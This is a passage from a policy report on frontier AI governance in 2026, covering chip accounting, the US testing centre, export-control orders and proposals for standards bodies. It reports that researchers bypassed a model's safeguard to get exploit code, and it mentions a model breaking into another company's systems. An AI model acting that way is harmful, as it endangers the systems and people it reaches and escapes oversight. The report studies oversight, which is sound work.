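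Inspectors would also miss chips that never entered the registry, either because smugglers took them before they were registered or because a country outside the agreement made them. The IAEA had a similar problem in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors checked the material it had declared. In 1997 the agency's board approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, so they can also look for undeclared activity.

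Ansari's April 2026 survey rates how ready various methods are. A method is "deployable" if working systems or prototypes exist, "near-term" if it needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" if it is plausible but nobody has a working prototype.

| Method | What an inspector could learn | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical inspection | Whether a listed chip is there | Deployable |
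| Trade data | Where large shipments went | Deployable |
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site runs a lot of chips | Deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI |
| Location by signal delay | Whether a chip is within a certain distance | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware requires R&D |
| Workload classification | Whether someone is training a model | Deployable if the customer cooperates; otherwise near-term |
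| Cryptographic records of training | What a training run involved | Requires R&D |

Governments could therefore start counting chips soon, but they would have to wait much longer to verify what the chips do.

### Finding undeclared chips

In November 2026, Bloomberg reporters found the serial number of an Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, in loan documents filed with Chinese regulators. The rack was in a data centre in Shanghai, and it is illegal to ship one to China without a US licence. The reporters typed the number into a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

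Gigabyte at first declined to name the buyer. It later compared serial numbers with its own records and found that it had shipped the equipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to the Russian trade site Astera's *Gigabyte выяснила происхождение обнаруженных в Китае серверов Nvidia*. Gigabyte had not established how the equipment got from Malaysia to China.

The maker's sales records identified only the first buyer. A chain of custody would have required the Malaysian customer to report a sale or explain at the next declaration why the rack was gone. Another company at the Shanghai site listed 32 servers without giving serial numbers, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*. That company had received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia labelled "storage chassis".

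Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page offers a public database that estimates the distribution of AI chips from customs and production figures. The database is useful for spotting a country that imports far more chips than its data centres could use, but chips smuggled in mislabelled crates may be missing from the customs figures for chips.

Nobody has a reliable total for AI chip smuggling. US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. C4ADS identified only $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving along regional routes between 2022 and 2025, but it linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the United States is investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive,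 Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips.

Huang may be right, but Nvidia sold the chips and so has an interest in the answer. A registry would let someone outside Nvidia check. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments considered diversion relatively small and insignificant. Those assessments now look too optimistic.

Insiders could report some of the chips that records miss. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House of Representatives still had to approve the bill.

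### Estimating chips from satellite images

Huawei designs its own AI chips, so they would not appear in a registry run by the United States and its allies. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on 6 November, nevertheless estimates that one large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power and uses 170 megawatts. On the assumptions used above, the site could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under four days.

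Epoch's analysts used satellite images to work out which buildings were running. They looked for finished structures, cars parked outside and coloured smears over the cooling towers, which appear when a fan is moving as the satellite takes its picture. They did not count one building in March 2026 because its cooling towers had no visible water vapour and a crane still stood over it, but its fans were turning by May. The analysts then estimated electrical power from the cooling equipment, and computing power from Huawei's disclosures, the chips available and their efficiency.

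Converting megawatts to chips is the least certain step. Epoch's figures imply about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for the buildings running in August 2026, and about 3.6 for a building due to open in 2028 with newer Huawei chips. An analyst who applied the lower figure to the 2028 building would overestimate its computing power by about 70 per cent. A government that could read the site's electricity meter would have the same difficulty unless it also knew which chips were inside.

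Satellites are also better at finding giant sites than small ones. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 3,200 of them need a little over 2 megawatts, excluding cooling, or just over 1 per cent of Horinger's power. A satellite analyst could easily mistake a data centre that small for a warehouse.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia because Huawei lacks advanced memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much as Nvidia. That would still be far more than 3,200 chips, so a regime without China would leave out enough chips for many frontier training runs.

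### Checking location by signal delay

Timing a chip's reply can help to prove where the chip is. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives one millisecond after the server sent the number, the signal travelled at most 300 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so the chip is usually within 100 kilometres.

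A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can also cause one. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near Kuala Lumpur, but can't prove that it is in Shanghai. If a chip keeps answering late, the regulator has a good reason to send an inspector. A chip moved from Frankfurt to Beijing would take at least 50 milliseconds longer to answer a server in Frankfurt. (Belfield gives the delay for a chip diverted to China as a few microseconds, which is far too short.)

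To cheat, the owner would have to extract the key and put it in a device near the landmark. A government with a specialised laboratory might manage this for one chip, but Ansari considers doing so for thousands economically implausible. Ansari also cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

Nvidia already sells something similar. It introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in late 2025, and customers install it themselves. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software can show where chips are but cannot switch them off, and that a smuggler could decline to install it.

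Nvidia partly closed that gap on 30 November 2026, when it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips so far and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections. Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer who refuses.

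No law required this, but the threat of one was probably a major reason for it. Huang was due to testify to the Senate three days later, and Congress was close to making such checks compulsory. This is still some evidence that a company will impose a standard without a regulator.

### The Chip Security Act

The proposed Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. By early December Congress had not passed it, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

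The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's own staff privately told him "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but it requires customers to use tracking software, which makes it hard for the company to argue that tracking is impossible.

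The bill's effect will depend on which method the department chooses. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) describes the version that a House committee approved in March, under which the security measures could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. An attestation is only a signed promise, so the department would learn little about a dishonest buyer from one. Rehman notes that the same version gives the department a year to impose the requirement.

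The Congressional Budget Office expects the work to require ten extra staff, costing $12 million up to 2031. They would write the regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. Ten people may be enough for that, but they could not also inspect data centres around the world, so the department would have to rely on Nvidia and its customers for most of the checking.

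### Verifying what chips compute

Software can infer what a chip is doing without access to the model or the data, because training runs draw power steadily and move data between chips in recognisable patterns. Ansari reports that programs trained on these signals have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

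Even 95 per cent accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of a cloud company's 1,000 large jobs are training runs, and the software correctly classifies 95 per cent of each kind of job. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs, such as climate simulations. That is accurate enough for choosing whom to question, but not for imposing a penalty.

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the training itself. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights it was working on and calculate a "hash", a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The developer would keep a full record of each training run. Inspectors would collect hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show which run each one came from. The two sides would then check that the record was genuine, using computers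 they both trusted.

Sampling works much as it does for counting. A large training run would leave fingerprints on thousands of chips, so a small sample would probably include at least one of those chips. Shavit left the design of a secure and efficient checking procedure to future work, and Ansari still rates the approach as requiring R&D.

Another proposal is to build into each chip a meter that counts its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that the meters would take another four years to become widespread. If the companies started now, inspectors could rely on the meters between 2032 and 2034. Until then, inspectors will have to get most of their information about computing from the companies that rent it out.

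### Cloud providers as intermediaries

A cloud provider records who rents its chips, how many and for how long, for billing. It can also cut a customer off. A 2023 executive order set out duties for American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, but the US government revoked it in January 2025.

A US export rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. These are companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau and some other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

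The threshold equals about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips would take more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule applies well below the scale of frontier training. If the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case were H100s, renting them to a Chinese company would now need a licence.

A restricted company can't avoid the rule by having a data centre train models for it. Suppliers must ask about a data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

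The rule requires data centres to check their customers, but it creates no general duty to report what those customers train. It also requires monthly reports on some chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. If the buyer is American-owned, the exporter can avoid a licence by reporting the product, quantity, computing power, parties and destination. Exporters don't have to report serial numbers, so officials could total the chips sent to Malaysia but could not trace a particular rack from there to Shanghai.

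The rule may also be open to a legal challenge. The Commerce Department had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill that would have given it the power to regulate this, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

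Customers can try to stay below a threshold by splitting their work. BLOOM, an open language model, took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Ansari cites a RAND analysis which found that a developer could in theory have hidden that run as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP. If the jobs were spread across providers, each provider would see only a modest customer unless they compared records. Many data centre operators know even less, because they rent out space and electricity to customers who bring their own chips. A standard would have to put the reporting duty on whoever controls the chips.

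### Secrecy and sovereignty

Competitors could use a list of a company's chips to work out how large a model it was planning, and a hostile state could use it to learn which building to attack. Many operators in Malaysia have also signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told a Malaysian newspaper that the government should therefore set up a secure and confidential reporting system first.

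Belfield would limit inspections to the largest clusters and to racks chosen at random. That should protect most secrets, though companies may still object. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. Remote checks are less intrusive, but they would not work in a laboratory that keeps its chips on a network with no outside connection, as the draft SL5 standard requires. Those chips could not respond to a landmark server, so an inspector would have to go in person.

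Sovereignty is a bigger obstacle for governments. Under the November rule, a Malaysian company may need Washington's permission to rent out chips it owns, in its own building, to a customer who has broken no Malaysian law. Malaysia has accepted this so far, but it depends on the United States for chips and even for the list of who bought them. A national registry verified by an international agency would give Malaysia the same information without making it answer to a foreign export office.

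Some proposals would also let a government disable chips remotely. This would make any agreement much easier to enforce, but governments would be much less willing to sign it, because the one with this power could use it in a dispute unrelated to AI safety. Some designs would require several governments to approve a shutdown, but Ansari found none worked out in detail. A standard limited to counting chips is more likely to be adopted.

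### Falling compute needs

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. They can also train a large model in secret and use its answers to train a smaller one that falls below a legal threshold. A fixed number of chips therefore becomes a less reliable measure of danger every year.

Inspection would also become harder if the computing power needed for a given ability fell. If it halved every year, 400 chips could do three years from now what takes 3,200 today. An inspector would need about 750 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 400 chips from 100,000, compared with 92 checks for the loss of 3,200.

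The missing chips might not have to be in one place. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is not clear whether this method could work for a frontier model, but if it did, satellite analysts would have no large site to find.

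Legal thresholds, by contrast, are under pressure to rise, and the drafters of the EU's Code suggested raising the EU's. Raising the threshold is reasonable for deciding which companies must write safety reports, but an inspector looking for stolen chips has to worry about what a thief could do with them. A chip-accounting standard should therefore set its own "significant quantity" and lower it as training becomes more efficient.

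## The United States federal approach: testing by agreement

The European Commission has strong legal powers over frontier models but few people who can test them. The US government, by contrast, has testing agreements with five leading developers and has examined models before their release, but no law entitles its testers to do so. In June 2026, however, it used an export law to take two of the world's most capable models off the market in a single day.

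### The testing centre and its agreements

CAISSI, the government's testing centre, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It became CAISSI in autumn 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

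Anthropic and OpenAI made the first testing agreements in August 2024, and the centre later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

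Developers frequently give the centre versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and testers want to know what someone could do after getting past the refusal. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, with experts from other agencies. Testers there can ask questions that few outside evaluators could, such as questions about nuclear weapons whose answers are state secrets.

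EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* puts the centre's initial budget, in March 2024, at $10 million, compared with £100 million for its British equivalent. The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives no current budget or staff numbers.

The same page describes duties that would be awkward for a regulator to combine. CAISI tests American models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, but it is also the industry's main point of contact in government. It is supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure US dominance of international standards. The FAA had a similar double role until 1996, when Congress removed its duty to promote aviation after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people.

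### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. In it, he gave several agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary system for examining models that are unusually good at hacking. A developer can take three steps under this system:

1. It asks the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests.
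2. It gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
3. It works with the government to choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early. They might include a power company that wants to find and fix its own weaknesses before criminals can use the model.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release, so the government could see a model well before the public does, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Thirty days include about 21 working days, just over the 20 that independent evaluators often need under the AEF-1 standard, but a developer can offer less time. Earlier drafts of the order reportedly allowed 90 days, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

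The order expressly creates no mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. It also sets no rule for what happens if the testers find something alarming on day 29. The threshold depends on hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that hacks poorly but could help someone design a pathogen. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

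Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies reviewed a draft of the framework in Washington on 4 August. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Forlini could not establish whether the White House was withholding the framework to protect national security, to avoid comment from outside experts or for some other reason.

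Some secrecy is sensible, since published hacking tasks could end up in training data and show attackers which weaknesses worry the government most. But a company needs to know whether the rules cover its model, and the government can tell it without revealing the tasks. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, compares the situation to export rules for encryption. For decades the government published the key length above which a product needed a licence, while keeping its own code-breaking methods secret. It could likewise announce which kinds of hacking ability trigger a review.

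De Mooy also wants a fixed time limit, after which a company could release its model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave the company its reasons in writing. Companies could appeal to another authority. Wilson Sonsini notes that the government currently has to share test results only "as appropriate", so a company may have too little information to dispute a decision.

The choice of trusted partners may matter even more, because an organisation with early access to a powerful hacking model can fix its systems before its competitors do, while a small hospital or software firm without an invitation has to wait. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with early access, and the government has not published how it chose them.

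De Mooy adds that the administration reportedly told CAISI, days after the order, to stop publishing its assessments of models. If so, the instruction did not cover every assessment, because CAISI later published one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. But independent results on the American models that most Americans use would be more useful to the public.

### How the government switched off two models

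On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations to help them defend their computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past one of Fable's safeguards. With the right prompt, the model identified several weaknesses in software and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The finding reached senior officials, and on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

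Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos again. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

Anthropic disputes that the bypass was serious. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models found the same weaknesses, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but the government published no technical evidence against it.

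9to5Mac reports that, in return for the controls being lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future releases. It also promised government testers earlier access, staff support and computing power. The government got by agreement several things that a regulator would normally get from a law.

### The legal power behind the order

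The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

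The department often sends private letters of this kind to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Using one on an AI model raised three new legal problems:

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- Anthropic's weights stayed on its servers, and foreign users only sent questions and received answers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that this kind of remote access was not an export.
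- The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner in the world.

A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Lifting the controls probably removed the need for a quick ruling, so the department could impose them again. In November it restricted remote access to chips, again without waiting for Congress to pass a bill on the subject.

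The order worked, whether or not a court would have upheld it. Wilful breaches of US export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, and Anthropic complied the same day. OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, and the government asked it to give the model to a small group of approved partners first. OpenAI agreed voluntarily, but the government had just switched off a competitor's models. The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, about two weeks after the partners.

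So the federal government lacks settled rules more than it lacks power, but its power is crude. An export order restricts who may use a model without addressing whether the model is safe. If Anthropic could have checked users' nationalities, every American could have kept using Fable, including any criminal who knew about the bypass. The government can also stop a model more easily than it can examine one. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to demand information from model developers. Trump could probably do the same, but his order relies on companies to volunteer their models.

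Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warns that, without broader safety rules, the department may have to keep issuing private, one-off orders. It also notes speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Published rules would make such suspicions easier to test, because anyone could check whether the government treated competitors the same way.

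### A missing standard for safeguard failures

The June dispute was partly about a measurement that nobody had defined. Officials and Anthropic agreed that researchers had bypassed a safeguard, but had no common scale for how bad that was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass, or "jailbreak", on four questions:

- How much more can a user do than with existing tools?
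- How many kinds of attack does the technique make possible?
- How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a real attack?
- How easily could someone else find or obtain the technique?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same. It might score high on the third. TechCentral reports that, also by Anthropic's account, the researchers simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The total would depend on how the companies combined the scores, and the government would still have to decide what score justifies a shutdown. This is a good subject for a standard because the disagreement is narrow and testers can run the same prompt on several models. But the companies that sell the models should not set the scale alone.

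### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the companies agreed to four layers of control over frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into computer systems on their own.
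2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies already check their accounts in much this way, but the law requires those audits, a public board inspects the auditors, and executives can go to prison for signing false statements. The accord has no equivalent of these safeguards. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

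No official could fine a signatory for breaking the accord, even if it skipped the external audit and one of its models then broke into another company, as OpenAI's did in July. Two older laws might still apply. The Federal Trade Commission could act if the company had deceived the public about its audits, and California could seek a fine if the company had written its promise to be audited into its published safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. A company could avoid liability under both laws by saying little publicly about its audits.

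The accord is still worth having if boards take it seriously, because a director who receives a bad audit report cannot later claim ignorance. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that the measures might eventually belong in law. After the accord, on 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by four senior officials, including the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others and to keep America ahead.

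### What the companies asked for at Évian

The heads of several AI companies had asked for common rules well before the accord. They met the G7 leaders in Évian, France, on 17 June, while Fable and Mythos were still offline. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter", and Sam Altman of OpenAI told them not to leave their responsibilities to companies like OpenAI.

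They had a reasonable commercial case, since a developer that sells one model in 100 countries does not want 100 different tests. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, accepts this in his piece for Brookings, but warns that a process limited to technical questions would solve the companies' problem while letting governments appear to act. He wants civil society involved, and standards that also cover how companies treat competitors and customers.

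### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July, Hassabis published a plan for a new body, funded by the AI companies, that would test frontier models for hacking, biological risks and deception, among other things. Most of its board would be independent technical experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reports that the body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if models became too dangerous.

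Altman and Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the plan within a day, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point.

Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit organisation that supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and is funded by them. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and can fine or expel them. Its power comes from a law that requires nearly every broker dealing with the public to join, so an expelled firm loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects it, hears appeals against its penalties and can take away its powers.

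The AI plan would create a body like FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, but no equivalent of the SEC, which supervises FINRA. CAISI has the expertise to supervise the new body but no legal authority over it or the companies. Until Congress granted that authority, a developer that disliked a test result could release its model anyway.

Capture, where the industry gains control of its supervisor, would also be a greater danger than it is at FINRA. If six companies paid equal shares, each would provide about 17 per cent of the budget, and any director would fear losing one. FINRA doesn't depend that much on any single firm. Even so, FINRA and the SEC missed the largest known Ponzi scheme, run by Bernard Madoff, who had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor. An independent majority on the board would help, but the companies should also have to pay a compulsory levy.

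TechCentral also objects that the plan cannot make Chinese developers submit their models, many of which have public weights that no one can withdraw, and that it would leave the government's export powers unchanged. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the June order "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company that became inconvenient.

### Amodei's federal agency

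Amodei argued in June for a federal agency modelled on the FAA, with statutory power to block unsafe models. Anthropic took the same position during the shutdown, asking for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

If an AI agency followed the FAA closely, its officials would write the safety requirements, approve the tests and refuse to certify a model that failed. Most of the FAA's money comes from taxes on tickets, fuel and cargo, so Boeing cannot cut the FAA's budget by refusing to cooperate. A similar tax on computing power or developers' revenue could fund the AI agency.

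Such an agency could still leave too much of the checking to the companies, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX, unless it had enough staff to repeat the most important tests itself.

The administration has shown little interest in requiring approval. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, said there would be no AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines before sale. Requiring approval could protect Anthropic and other rich companies from smaller competitors, unless the law covered only the most capable models.

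### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, drafted a more detailed alternative, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. It would also require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation".

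The verifier would propose its own tests and methods, and the Under Secretary would approve them before granting the licence. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Unlike an Illinois auditor, it would judge whether the developer's framework is good enough, not only whether the developer follows it. The government could also read the full report.

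The bill would replace most of the state laws and close several other gaps in them. Developers would have to report stolen weights within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Smaller frontier developers could be fined as well as large ones, and each day of a violation would count as a separate violation. A company that hid a theft for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

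The bill's weakest part is the standard verifiers would apply, which accepts safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. There is no agreed way to make that comparison, which might mean weighing faster drug research against a small chance of an attack that kills thousands. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, and the developer would choose which to hire. The bill provides for conflict-of-interest rules, a yearly report to Congress on verifiers' independence, and revoking the licences of verifiers whose approved models turn out to be inadequately protected. But verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct. Some protection may be necessary for anyone to take the job, but it removes a strong reason to be careful.

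Companies would not need approval to release a model, but the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order to stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using one that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could be punished by up to ten years in prison.

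If these rules had applied to the June shutdown, Lutnick would have had to give Anthropic his reasons, describe any fix that would end the order, and inform Congress within three days. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing, but he would have had 30 days to decide the result, so the 19-day shutdown could have ended before he ruled. The courts could have reviewed a provisional order in that time only on constitutional grounds.

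The order might also have been illegal under the bill, which uses the state laws' threshold for catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). If weaker models really could do what Fable did, the bypass probably fell short of that threshold. The bill would make emergency orders the only way for the government to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe, but an official could still cite a different ground, such as the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the model, as Lutnick's letter did.

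### Comparing the proposals

| | Hassabis's standards body | Amodei's agency, if it followed the FAA | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the tests | The body's technical experts | Federal officials | Licensed verifiers, with the Under Secretary's approval |
| Who pays | AI companies | Mostly taxes on the industry's customers | Developers hire the verifiers |
| Who can block a release | Nobody at first; later the body, if Congress makes its tests compulsory | The agency | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
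| Protection against capture | Independent majority on the board | Public funding; other rules depend on the statute | Licensing, conflict-of-interest rules and yearly reports to Congress |

The best design would probably combine Amodei's agency with the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. A few officials with their own testers could set the requirements, assign a verifier to each developer and charge the developer for the work. CAISSI's staff would be the obvious first recruits, but the bill does not mention the centre.

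Hassabis wanted the standards body running before the end of 2026. As far as the public record shows, nobody had set it up by early December, and Congress had neither created Amodei's agency nor passed the FRONTIER Act.

A more modest organisation, the Appia Foundation, does exist. OpenAI helped to found it, and the non-profit Linux Foundation hosts it. Its purpose is to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents it as a way for institutions in different countries to trust one another's work. But Appia has no power over developers, so its criteria will bind only those whose customers or governments require them.

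## The Paris Declaration and the proposed Manchester Compact

No worldwide agreement requires companies to test frontier models or governments to regulate them. Governments have instead signed joint statements, which have become more specific over time. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier models could cause serious harm. In the Paris Declaration of November 2026, nine governments and nine companies promised shared test methods, incident alerts and ways to shut models down, but the United States and China did not join.

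### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In its framework, each company had to set its own thresholds for when a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

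It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had done so by December 2025, all of which had signed the commitments. The other eight of the 20 signatories, including IBM, Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had published nothing that METR counted, ten months after the deadline.

It is much harder to check whether a company follows its framework. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had released the Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

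The commitments probably had more effect through later laws. By 2025 most leading developers had a framework, so California's legislators and the drafters of the EU's Code could require one without inventing something new.

### What the signatories promised in Paris

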